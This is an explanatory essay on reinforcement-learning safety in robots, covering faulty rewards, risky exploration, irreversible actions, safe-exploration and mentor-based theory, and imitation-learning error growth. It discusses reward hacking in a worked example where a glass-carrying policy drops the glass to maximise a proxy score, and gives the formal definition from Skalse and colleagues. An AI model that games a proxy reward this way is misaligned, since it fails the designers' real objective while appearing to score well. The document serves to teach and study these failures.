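# Safety risks of reinforcement learning in physical systems: faulty rewards, dangerous exploration and irreversible actions

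## Why a wrong physical action differs from a wrong word

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results. Engineers have used it to train programs that play board games and video games, as well as machines that move, such as walking robots and robot arms. A bad move in a game can lose the game, but a bad movement by a robot arm may drop an object or hit a person nearby, and the damage is still there when the next trial begins. The safety problem has three parts: the score may reward the wrong behaviour, learning requires actions whose results nobody knows in advance, and some of those results are permanent.

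### How a robot learns from reward

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a glass of water from a table to a shelf. The *state* of the arm and its surroundings at any moment includes the angles and speeds of the joints, the position of the glass, and the friction between glass and gripper. The robot observes only part of this state. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, that a camera image can show an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain. An *action* is one command to the motors. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to its next action. After each action, the training software computes a *reward*, a number meant to measure how well the task is going.

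In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial for engineers, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) write the goal of training as finding the policy with the highest expected *discounted return*. The return of one attempt is the sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. "Expected" means averaged over everything that chance affects. The discount makes near rewards count for more than distant ones, and the effect can be large. If γ is 0.99 and the robot earns a single reward of 1 for putting the glass on the shelf at step 300, that reward adds only about 0.05 to the return at the start of the attempt. A penalty for breaking the glass at step 300 shrinks by the same factor.

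An *episode* is one attempt from start to finish, and a *reset* then returns the robot and scene to a starting state. Schoellig and colleagues work through a small example in which a cart on a rail has to swing a pole upright and keep it balanced. The program can push the cart left or right, or leave it alone. The reward is highest when the pole is upright and barely turning and the cart is near the centre. An episode ends if the cart leaves its permitted stretch of rail. The program starts with no knowledge of the physics. It uses a large number of attempts to estimate the return from each action in each state, and comes to favour the actions with the highest estimates.

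The quality of those estimates depends on the variety of actions the program has tried, which *exploration* provides. The cart program usually takes the action it estimates to be best, but with a small probability it takes a random one instead. Random pushes ruin some attempts, and performance can get worse for a while during training, but without them the program might never discover a better push. A robot arm chooses from a continuous range of commands, so its policy typically draws each command at random from a spread around a preferred value. Engineers call the deviation from that value exploration noise.

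Most of this trial and error takes place in simulation, where a reset only means restoring some numbers in memory. Engineers then run the finished policy on a physical machine, a step called sim-to-real transfer, and have to deal with any inaccuracies in the simulation. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists friction, motor behaviour and time delays among the usual mismatches. A policy can also learn from a fixed set of recordings. This requires no new trials, so exploration does no damage, but the policy may later encounter situations that the recordings hardly cover.

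The remaining option is to learn on the robot itself. Each real attempt uses up time, equipment and energy, and often requires a person to supervise and reset the scene. According to Schoellig and colleagues, the common methods, which learn without a model of the physics, need very large numbers of trials and do not guarantee safety on their own.

### A text token and a motor command

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers also train these models with reinforcement learning, where the action is a token instead of a motor command. The two problems look similar in theory, but a mistake has different consequences in each.

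Software can delete a language model's bad token before it affects anyone. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024) describes a model that produces a special marker once it has begun an unsafe answer, then starts the answer over. The software deletes everything up to the marker before returning the final answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) describes a model that removes and rewrites only its most recent tokens, which discards less text when the problem appears late. Both methods depend on withholding the draft, because a user who watches the words appear will have read the unsafe text before it is deleted.

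Engineers can also hold back motor commands, using a safety filter that checks each proposed command and replaces any it classifies as unsafe. This is harder than checking text. Gao and colleagues require the filter to finish within the control deadline, use a fresh estimate of the state and have a feasible alternative ready. A language model can review a whole paragraph after writing it, but a filter has to assess a movement from its predicted effects.

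A robot has to act on time because its surroundings keep changing while it computes. Black, Ren and colleagues (2025) of the robotics company Physical Intelligence write in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* that a robot, unlike a chatbot, cannot "stop and think". They used a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. The model needed about 108 milliseconds to produce a plan for a robot that takes 50 commands a second, so each new plan arrived roughly five commands late. Meanwhile, the robot kept following its previous plan. A glass that slips from the gripper falls nearly 6 centimetres in 108 milliseconds.

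Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such delays in *VLALagBench*, a set of simulated tasks in which the robot handles moving objects. With the target moving at 10 centimetres a second, a delay of 100 milliseconds cut the success rate from 71.5% to 40.5% in one task and from 86.5% to 74.0% in another. Success fell partly because the robot acted on an outdated image, since the target had moved a centimetre by the time the plan was ready, and partly because the robot paused while it waited. In a scene where nothing moves, the same delay only makes the job take longer.

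Undoing an effect is harder than discarding a plan. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) distinguish what a software agent holds in its working context from what it has changed in the world. Deleting text always restores the context, but changes to the world can be only partly reversed, to a degree that depends on what the agent did. Their subject is software, but the distinction also fits robots well. A robot arm can return to its position of ten seconds ago, but a glass it dropped stays on the floor. Even the return movement takes time and can knock something else over. In simulation, an engineer can restore any moment of an episode, even mid-stride. Sun and colleagues point out that a physical robot generally can't be reset this way and has to move to reach a given state again.

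A wrong physical action can also harm people more directly than a wrong sentence, because a reader usually stands between the sentence and any physical damage, and may doubt, check or ignore it. Text can still hurt a reader directly, through cruelty or a frightening falsehood. A robot arm, however, may strike a bystander who never gave it an instruction. *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) stresses that a robot can cause harm through its own unsupervised actions, and gives the example of a rescue robot that injures disaster victims while saving them. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) makes a similar point and adds that the outcome may be irreversible. These arguments are based on how the machines work rather than on injury counts, but the mechanism is hard to dispute.

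The last difference is that stopping can itself be dangerous. A language model that halts leaves an unfinished sentence, and most industrial machines come to rest when someone presses the emergency stop and the power goes off, but a walking robot that loses power falls over. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, by Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), engineers at Siemens, examines this problem. In an ordinary machine, two monitored switches cut the power, and the paper cites a calculated chance of dangerous failure of about 1.45 in a billion per hour for such a pair. A humanoid has to keep balancing to stay safe, and nobody has established a comparable figure for its balancing policy.

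Ding and colleagues built a small work cell, 3 metres by 1.5, around a commercial humanoid and guarded its open side with a light curtain. The robot took between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds to come to a balanced standstill, and the worst-case time from detection to standstill was about 1.1 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second, the speed assumed by the relevant standard, covers nearly 1.8 metres in that time, more than the depth of the cell. The engineers also cut the robot's communication link in four different ways, three times each, and it stopped without toppling in all twelve trials. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because by the usual formula for a test with no failures, twelve successes are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 22%.

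In some states, a robot has no safe way to stop. Sun and colleagues call a state stoppable if a fixed emergency routine started there has at least a chosen probability of reaching a stable standing posture without a fall or a forbidden collision. A robot with one foot in the air may have to finish its step first, because freezing abruptly can cause the fall it is meant to prevent. Arms bolted to a bench are easier to stop safely, but there are exceptions. Gao and colleagues warn that removing power may release a load, and a gripper that needs current to stay closed would drop whatever it was holding.

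### Tokens that pay bills and delete files

A wrong word can also be a wrong action when a language model operates as an agent, as many now do, because software carries out its output. A few tokens can send an email, settle a payment or delete the only copy of a file. Zhai and colleagues list settled payments and data deleted without a backup as irreversible, and observe that a better planner cannot unsend an email.

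To find out how common such actions are, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) rated 536 software tools that agents can call on a five-level scale of reversibility. Their paper, *Can You Undo It?*, puts 115 of them, about 21%, in the least reversible class. That class includes posting a public message, because deleting it does not make its readers forget it. The ratings are drafts and depend on judgement. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, 75 stayed the same, 67 moved to a less reversible class and six moved to a more reversible one, so 115 may be too low.

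The useful distinction is therefore between output that a person reads, such as a chatbot's answer, and output that a machine executes, such as an agent's payment order. Every motor command is executed, even a harmless one. Software agents can also often undo a mistake by restoring a copy of a file saved before editing, but a robot that breaks a glass has no copy to restore.

### Dropped objects, collisions and dead ends

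Bad outcomes in robot learning come in three main kinds. The simplest is the dropped object, as when the gripper loses the glass. In a collision, the robot hits something or somebody: the arm swings into the hand of a person reaching for the same shelf. How badly that hurts depends on the speed and effective mass of the arm, the area of contact and the stiffness of the body part, and the technical specification for robots that work beside people limits speed on that basis. The third kind is the unrecoverable state, from which the robot cannot, by its own actions, get back to where the task can be done. Suppose the arm wedges its elbow behind the shelf and no movement of its joints will free it. Nothing has broken and nobody is hurt, but the learning has stopped. (Theorists express recoverability as a condition on which states the robot can reach from which others.)

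Any of these can be an intervention-requiring failure, which a person must fix before training can continue. The damage may or may not be permanent. An irreversible action has an effect that no later action can undo, but much of what goes wrong in a robot laboratory can be repaired, even if the repair is expensive.

Zhai and colleagues divide software actions into four classes: those that change nothing in the world, those with an exact inverse, those with no inverse but an acceptable remedy, and those with no remedy or only a prohibitively expensive one. These classes also help to sort physical actions. Looking at the glass changes nothing. Setting it on the wrong shelf has an inverse, spilled water has a remedy, and a shattered glass has neither. What counts as "prohibitively expensive" is open to argument, since an owner can replace a cheap tumbler but not an heirloom, although both break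 in the same way.

Whether an effect counts as reversible can also depend on who has to reverse it. Waghmare and Sufi count an effect as exactly restorable only if the agent can restore it without another person's help. By that standard, if a glass rolls under a cupboard where the robot can't reach it, the effect is not exactly restorable, even if the glass is intact and a person could fetch it with a broom.

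| Event | Can the robot put it right? | Can a person put it right? | Kind of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass set on the wrong shelf | Yes | Yes | Costly: a few seconds |
| Water spilled | Only if it can mop and refill | Yes | Costly: some work |
| Intact glass rolls out of reach | No | Yes | Unrecoverable state, nothing permanent |
| Arm wedged behind the shelf | No | Yes | Unrecoverable state, nothing permanent |
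| Glass shatters | No | No, only replace it | Irreversible |
| Arm crushes a finger | No | Treatment may help, perhaps not fully | Irreversible, and a person bears it |

### Five hundred attempts with a glass

Small risks add up quickly over many steps. Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that carrying the glass to the shelf takes 300 control steps, or six seconds at 50 commands a second. At each step, exploration noise has a 0.1% chance of making the robot drop the glass. The chance of completing all 300 steps without a drop is 0.999^300, or about 0.74, so about 26% of episodes end in a drop. If every drop breaks a glass, 500 training episodes break about 130 glasses, give or take ten or so by chance.

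In simulation, a broken glass doesn't matter because the reset restores it. On a physical robot, someone has to clean up 130 broken glasses after 500 episodes, which is a short training run for methods that need so much data. To break only one glass in a hundred episodes, the engineers would have to reduce the risk per step to about 1 in 30,000. This calculation assumes that the risk is constant, but in real training it might fall as the policy learns to grip more firmly, or rise when the robot explores faster movements.

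Exploration breaks the glass here even if the policy's preferred command is right at every step. The noise alone opens the gripper.

A faulty reward can lead the robot to break the glass even without noise. The true objective is what the designers want, including things they never wrote down. Here, it is an intact glass on the shelf. The robot trains on a proxy reward that stands in for this objective. Suppose the designers subtract 1 point per step to encourage speed, add 100 points when the glass reaches the shelf, and end the episode if the glass falls. Ignoring the discount, a careful carry that takes 300 steps scores −300 + 100 = −200, while letting go at the first step scores −1. The policy with the highest return therefore drops the glass immediately. This mismatch between proxy reward and true objective is called reward misspecification, and behaviour that exploits it to raise the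 score while failing the task is called reward hacking. The balancing cart avoids this problem because its reward is never negative, so ending an episode early cannot increase its return.

Exploration or a bad reward can cause an error, and irreversibility removes the chance to correct it. If the arm nudges the glass over the edge of the table, a fall of one metre takes about 0.45 seconds, or 23 control steps. A model with Black and colleagues' delay spends the first five of those steps on an outdated plan. If the arm cannot get underneath in the time left, the robot can no longer save the glass, even though it has not yet hit the floor. A penalty at the moment of impact may teach the policy to avoid the edge next time, but it comes too late to prevent this break.

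The sources of risk also compound. Suppose a reward for speed leads the policy to finish the same path in 150 steps, half the original time, which makes the accelerations four times as large. If the chance of a drop rises in proportion, to 0.4% per step, about 45% of episodes end in a drop and 500 episodes break about 226 glasses, even though the exploration noise hasn't changed. An engineer could make most drops reversible by training with a plastic cup, but it would fall just as often and somebody would have to pick it up each time.

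## Proofs about exploring where some mistakes cannot be undone

The count of 130 broken glasses assumed that somebody replaced the glass after every break. Most of the mathematical theory of reinforcement learning assumes more generally that the learner can always get back to where it was and try something else. A smaller body of work studies what a learner can achieve without this assumption. The results are proofs, so whether they apply to a robot depends on whether it meets their conditions.

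### Why the usual guarantees need a way back

Theorists model a learning task as a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call such a process *ergodic* if every state can be reached from every other under some policy. They put this informally as "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Pushing a steel ball around a closed tray with a robot arm is a roughly ergodic task, but carrying a glass is not, because no policy can make the glass whole again after it shatters.

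Writers on safe exploration usually call a Markov decision process "ergodic" if every state can be reached from every other under some policy. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) calls such a process "communicating" and uses "ergodic" for a much stronger condition, that the learner keeps returning to every state no matter what policy it follows.

The *diameter* of a process is the average time the fastest policy takes to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where that time is longest. A single unrecoverable state makes the diameter infinite.

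Most guarantees for learning algorithms concern *regret*, which is the reward the best policy would have collected minus the reward the learner collected. A good algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so its average regret per step shrinks towards zero. If the diameter is finite, a mistake loses roughly the reward missed on the way back, but if there is a trap, one mistake can lose all the reward from then on. *Oracle-Efficient Regret Minimization in Factored MDPs with Unknown Structure* (2020) notes that useful regret bounds therefore require some restriction on how the states connect.

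*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an example called "Heaven or Hell". The learner has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner cannot tell beforehand which is which. If the rewards are 1 and 0 per step, a learner that tosses a coin loses half the available reward on average. Any other rule loses at least that much on average under one of the two possible assignments of rewards to actions.

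Common exploration methods make traps more dangerous. The R-MAX algorithm, for instance, adds a bonus equal to the highest possible reward to any action whose result is not yet well known. In an ergodic task, this makes the learner explore efficiently. But a robot at a table with a glass on it would also earn the bonus for pushing the glass over the edge, because it has never done so before.

### A required chance of getting home

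Moldovan and Abbeel replace the assumption of ergodicity with a requirement. The designers choose a home state and a *safety level* δ, such as 0.98. At a random moment somebody recalls the robot, which then switches from its exploring policy to a return policy. The exploring policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

average chance of getting from the state at recall to the home state ≥ δ.

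The average covers both chance events and ignorance of how the world works. The method represents this ignorance as a *belief*, a probability distribution over the possible rules of motion. A model helicopter that is learning to fly, for example, must be able to land safely with probability δ whenever the experimenters end the flight. Requiring δ = 1 would usually be too strict, because there is almost always some unlucky sequence of events that could break the machine.

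Simpler definitions of safety are wrong. A list of forbidden states and actions is not enough, because the same action can belong to both a safe policy and an unsafe one. Requiring a way back to exist in every possible world is not enough either. Suppose the arm reaches behind the shelf, and only one of two movements, up or left, will free it, while the other will wedge it permanently. A way back exists in either case, but the robot doesn't know which movement to make.

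Averaging the possible worlds into one model also fails. If a gate is equally likely to be unlocked or permanently locked, each push in the averaged model has a 50% chance of success. A robot that keeps pushing therefore seems certain to get through eventually, but it actually has a 50% chance of being shut in.

Moldovan and Abbeel also prove that even deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is *NP-hard* in general, which means that no known algorithm solves every large instance in a reasonable time. They do this by turning 3SAT, a well-known hard problem, into a question about whether a robot can get home. In 3SAT, each clause lists three true-or-false conditions, and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies at least one condition in every clause. On its way home, the robot must pass through one of three gates for each clause, and a gate opens only if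 its condition is true. If all assignments are equally likely under the belief, the robot has some chance of getting home exactly when the 3SAT problem has a solution. A fast general test for whether a safe policy exists would therefore solve 3SAT quickly too.

They instead use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. It uses the averaged model but subtracts a penalty for uncertainty about each movement. If a movement either always works or never works, and the belief assigns probability p to it working, the penalty is 2p(1 − p). This is zero when the result is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.5 at even odds. The algorithm first computes the best return policy, then finds the exploring policy that learns most while meeting the stricter condition, and repeats both calculations after every step. Any policy that meets the condition is δ-safe under the belief, but the algorithm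 also rejects some safe policies. In one small test, it overestimated a 20% chance of getting stuck by a factor of two.

Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method on a simulated rover, using a height map of a real 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars divided into 20-metre squares. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could drive into a crater and be unable to leave. Each run lasted 15,000 steps, and the score was the reduction in entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the heights.

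| Explorer | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no safety requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |
| δ = 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| δ = 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| δ = 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |

The ordinary explorer soon got stuck in a crater, so even the most cautious rover learned more than twice as much. Safety and learning do not always conflict, since a stuck robot learns nothing more. But relaxing the requirement from 0.98 to 0.70 increased the gain almost fivefold, so caution still limited learning. A rover that used the averaged model without the penalty did as badly as the ordinary explorer, even at δ = 0.98.

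These results come from simulations on a single map, and the rover could measure the height of distant ground before driving there, which many robots can't do. Moldovan and Abbeel consider such advance information critical for safety, but a gripper usually can't measure the friction of a glass from across the table. The Martian grid was also small, with 5,000 squares. An arm with six joints and only ten positions per joint has a million states, even without counting its speed or the position of the glass. The guarantee also depends on the belief. If the belief assigns no probability to a hidden crack in the glass, the calculated 98% may be far too high.

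### Agents that must try everything

Suppose a robot faces a button that it has never pressed. The button may open a useful cupboard or cut the robot's power for good. One compromise is to press it less and less often. Say that from step 2 onwards the robot presses the button with probability 1/t at step t, independently of what happened before. The chance that it has not pressed the button by step n is

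(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/3) … (1 − 1/n) = 1/n,

which shrinks to zero. The robot will eventually press the button with certainty, even though the chance at any one step also shrinks to zero. If the probability is 1/t² instead, the chance of no press by step n is

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9) … (1 − 1/n²) = (n + 1)/(2n),

which approaches one half. In half of all runs the robot never presses the button, so it may never learn about the cupboard.

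An agent following the first schedule runs into every trap, while one following the second may miss every opportunity. The first schedule has the advantage that the rate of exploration can fall towards zero without exploration ever stopping. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) used this in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* to build a theoretical agent called Inq, which explores more when it expects to learn more. Inq was the first agent shown to be *strongly asymptotically optimal* in every environment that follows computable probabilities. This means that in any of those environments, with probability 1, its expected discounted reward from the present onwards approaches the best achievable value.

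This standard is more lenient than low regret, because it compares the agent with the best policy from its current position. An agent at the bottom of a pit counts as optimal if no policy could do better from there. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) went on to prove, in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, that even this standard is dangerous. If an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then for any event, such as the agent's destruction, with probability 1 the event either happens or becomes inaccessible. "Inaccessible" means roughly that, after some point, the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to cause the event with more than a negligible chance. When the event is destruction, they call the second outcome incapacitation.

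The theorem has two main conditions. First, the agent must be guaranteed to become optimal in all computable environments, so its designers cannot rule any of them out in advance. Second, the real environment must satisfy "No Heaven", meaning that no sequence of actions can bring the agent's value arbitrarily close to the maximum, which would require near-perfect reward practically forever. The theorem also assumes that the environment is never reset. Its conclusion holds even without "No Heaven" for the three asymptotically optimal agents that Cohen and colleagues review, including Inq.

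The button example illustrates the proof. Suppose the agent presses the button n times and then stops forever. A second environment could match the real one in everything so far, but give maximal reward forever after the next press. The agent's experience would be the same in both, so it would stop pressing in the second environment too, and its value there would stay below the best achievable. That contradicts the guarantee, so the agent has to keep pressing. The "No Heaven" assumption is necessary because an agent that already received maximal reward forever would lose nothing by ignoring the button.

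The same argument applies to any computable plan of any fixed length, in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If each attempt destroys the agent with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this limit is about 37% after 1,000 attempts and about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000.

Cohen and colleagues concede that "incapacitated", the term for the second outcome, doesn't suit a chess program that cannot destroy itself, but they argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability before destruction became impossible. A welding arm bolted to the floor seems closer to the chess program. If its cage and speed limits prevent it from causing serious damage, it may still be able to do everything its owner wants, and making destruction impossible is then good engineering.

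An agent can avoid this outcome by giving up the guarantee. A Bayesian agent, which weighs possible environments by their probability and maximises expected reward, may decide that further exploration would lower its expected reward. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% prior probability that this time never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and receives nothing, the probability that it will never give a reward rises to about 99%. Another try would then lower the expected value to at most 0.46, so the agent stops exploring. It may therefore miss a reward that becomes available at step 200, and no proof can rule this out.

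### Asking a mentor

A learner can discover some things without trying them itself. Cohen and colleagues also describe an agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. They prove that, in the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as its mentor and the probability of handing over falls to zero.

They tested Mentee on simulated 10-by-10 grids, where each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap. Entering a trap brought a penalty of 30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the mentor and the three asymptotically optimal agents, and the mentor chose about 7% of Mentee's moves. The guarantee covers only exploration, so Mentee can still destroy itself through a wrong prediction when it follows its own plan.

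*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) treats the risk of catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, as the quantity to control. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The product of these payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe over all steps. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's.

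When the payoffs from each step are multiplied, an early disaster can't be averaged away. If a robot destroys itself once in a million steps, its average loss is one millionth per step, which is excellent by the usual definition of regret. Plaut and colleagues instead require the total extra risk to approach zero as the planned number of steps grows. The agent never sees its payoffs, because in reality people can observe whether an accident happened but not how probable it was.

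To learn from the mentor's answers, the agent has to apply them to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*: if the mentor's action was right in one situation, taking it in a similar one increases the risk by at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. They prove that this assumption alone is not enough, because for any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero, there is a task in which the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe over a long enough run, even though the mentor never would.

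To illustrate the proof with numbers, suppose the range of possible situations is divided into 10,000 equal sections, and a coin toss decides which of two actions is safe in each. Advice about one section then does not help with the others. The wrong action carries a risk of catastrophe of at most 1 in 20,000, falling to zero at the edges of the section, so similar situations still have similar risks. An agent that asks for advice only a hundred times has to guess in nearly every section and is wrong in about half of them. Any one error is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but over a million steps the agent's chance of avoiding one is only about 4 in a million.

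The result changes if the mentor's behaviour is regular enough to learn. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is learnable by the standard measures of complexity, which makes the class too limited to fit every possible pattern of safe and unsafe actions. For some of these classes, the situations must also not be too concentrated in a few places. Under these conditions, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking for help both go to zero. It keeps a weighted set of candidate policies and usually follows one of them, but asks for help when the situation is too far from any in which the mentor advised the action that policy would take. It also occasionally asks at random to update the weights.

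In the 2024 model, the agent tries only to avoid catastrophe. The 2025 extension by Plaut and colleagues adds a task with rewards, irreversible changes of state and no resets. It also compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place but acts independently. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent falls into Hell, the agent's regret includes all the reward it then misses. Plaut and colleagues prove that the average regret per step and the rate at which the agent asks for help both go to zero, again assuming learnable mentors and local generalisation. They know of no earlier proof that covers an infinite number of states under such conditions.

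The guarantee improves very slowly, however. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on the number of questions grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps. For an arm described by six joint angles, the exponent is 13/14. Ignoring constants, that allows about 370,000 questions in the first million steps, and the allowed rate falls to 1% only after about 10²⁸ steps. This is a worst-case bound, so a real agent might ask far less often. Plaut and colleagues state that the algorithm is not ready for practical use and that it needs an exact measure of how unfamiliar each situation is, which nobody can yet provide reliably.

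### Copying an expert with continuous commands

An expert can also provide recorded demonstrations for the robot to imitate, and robot training often begins this way. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that small copying errors can still grow into large ones. Its theorems also cover reinforcement learning from fixed recordings.

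If the copied command is slightly wrong, the robot drifts a little off the demonstrated path, to a place where the recordings offer less guidance, and its next command may be worse. For discrete actions such as text tokens, earlier theory shows that the total error grows at most polynomially with the number of steps, and in some cases extra steps do no harm, because a learner can choose exactly the same token as the expert. When commands vary continuously, an exact match is practically impossible, so some error remains even after many demonstrations.

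Simchowitz and colleagues prove that this residual error can grow exponentially. They construct tasks in which the expert moves smoothly and disturbances die out on their own. Any learned policy that is also smooth, depends only on the current state and has at most a fixed amount of random noise can have an error at least proportional to 1.05ᴴ times the achievable training error, where H is the number of steps. This factor is about 130 after 100 steps and more than two million after 300, although the error stops growing once it reaches a ceiling.

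The reason is that the demonstrations don't show which correction is right. Before the robot adds its correction, any deviation from the path becomes 1.1 times as large at the next step in one possible world, and −1.1 times as large in another. A correction of −1.1 times the deviation removes the error at once in the first world but more than doubles it at every step in the second. Every proportional correction lets the error grow by at least 10% a step in at least one of the two worlds. An expert who never leaves the path provides no evidence about which world is real. In the main theorem, the robot would stay stable if it did nothing, but then it would not be copying the expert.

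In a simulation of such a task, the error on held-out demonstrations fell during training while the error in execution rose. Random commands eventually did better than all the learned policies, because the system damped the effects of the random commands. An engineer who compares policies only on recorded demonstrations could therefore choose a worse one.

These are worst cases, and common techniques avoid some of them. One is *action chunking*, in which the policy plans several commands at once and the robot carries them out before the policy receives a new observation. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that sufficiently long chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable without feedback from the policy. Many robot arms nearly meet this condition because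 a fast low-level controller moves the gripper to whatever position the policy specifies. However, chunking makes the robot react late if the glass moves in the middle of a chunk.

Chunking is not enough if the system is unstable without constant correction, as a balancing robot is. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, for some such systems, no method that learns only from ordinary expert demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in its errors. Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to add random noise to some of the expert's commands, so that the recordings show how the expert recovers. On a physical robot, this noise brings back part of the risk that imitation was meant to avoid, because an expert carrying a glass with a shaking arm will sometimes drop it.

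### What real robots have that the theorems leave out

The theorem's "with probability 1" describes a robot that runs forever, but real robots have finite lives. For the robot that presses the button with probability 1/t, the risk over a finite life depends on how dangerous each press is. If the first press is fatal, only one robot in a thousand survives the first 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds at 50 commands a second. But if each press has a 0.1% chance of being fatal, a robot that runs without a break for ten years presses the button only about 23 times, and its risk of a fatal press is about 2%. The theorem applies equally to both robots, so an engineer can't use it alone to predict how soon the damage will come.

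Robots also start with prior knowledge. The proof about asymptotically optimal agents relies on the agent taking seriously the possibility that one more press will bring perfect reward forever. No engineer designs a warehouse robot around the possibility that driving off the loading dock will bring such a reward. Cohen and colleagues make a similar point about people, recalling that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but never tested it. They keep their theory this general because, they argue, advanced agents will meet situations nobody has listed. That concern is fair for a household robot but weaker for a robot arm that does the same job every day. In either case, prior knowledge protects the robot only where that knowledge is correct.

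Finally, robots have human supervisors, but they answer more slowly than the mentor in the proofs. In the models of Plaut and colleagues, the mentor answers within the same step, which would last 20 milliseconds for a robot that takes 50 commands a second. A person can't reply that fast. A supervisor can decide whether the robot should pick up a glass, but can't choose each correction while the glass slips, so the robot would have to ask early, while it can still wait safely.

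Plaut and colleagues sort the assumptions that make learning guarantees possible into three groups: the agent can recover from any error, it has prior knowledge, or it can get outside help. The methods engineers use on robots also provide recoverability, prior knowledge or outside help, but usually only in part.

| Method | Assumption it supplies | Where the assumption can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Training in simulation | Every error is recoverable | The real physics differs |
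| Resets by a person or a learned reset policy | Most errors are recoverable | Broken objects and injuries |
| Plastic cups, padding, low speeds | Mistakes during training cause no lasting harm | The real job involves glass and full speed |
| Training under a constraint | Prior knowledge, such as a safe starting policy | The starting policy is not safe in a new setting |
| Safety filter | Prior knowledge of which actions are dangerous | An unforeseen danger, or no safe alternative left |
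| Safety critic with a recovery policy | Learned knowledge of danger, and a way back | Too few examples of danger, or a warning too late |
| Human intervention during training | Outside help | The person is slow or not watching |
| Demonstrations | Outside help in advance | The robot drifts away from the recorded states |

Plaut and colleagues describe two constrained training algorithms that provably respect constraints not specified in advance. Both require a policy that is already safe by some margin, periodic resets, and measurements of the safety cost. A safety critic also needs examples of violations before it can learn to predict them. These have to come from simulation, old records, or a robot whose mistakes do little enough damage to be acceptable.

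## Rewards and constraints on paper: formal results and an audit of published reward functions

The proofs about traps and mentors assume that the reward is right, and therefore that a robot that gets home safely with a high return has done what its owner wanted. In practice, engineers write the reward by hand or train a model to produce it, for example by scoring video of the robot, and either can be wrong. Researchers can investigate these errors with little more than pen and paper. Theorists have studied how far a reward can depart from its designers' wishes before optimising it makes things worse, and others have read the reward functions in published papers and worked out which behaviour earns the higher score.

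### When two rewards disagree

Let R be the *true reward*, which scores every action in every state exactly as the designers would want, and let R̃ be the proxy reward that the robot trains on. J(π, R) is the expected discounted return of a policy π under R. Training optimizes J(π, R̃), but the designers want a policy with a high J(π, R). Apart from a constant factor, J(π, R) is a weighted average of the rewards for each action in each state. Each weight is the share of time the policy spends taking that action in that state, with early steps counting for more. These weights are called the policy's *occupancy measure*.

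Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. They call R and R̃ *hackable* if there are two policies, π₁ and π₂, such that

J(π₁, R̃) < J(π₂, R̃) but J(π₁, R) > J(π₂, R).

A training run that moves from π₁ to π₂ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are *unhackable*. The true reward is an idealisation, since nobody can write it down in full. Skalse and colleagues also note that rewards for single states and actions cannot express every possible ranking of policies, so some goals may not fit this format.

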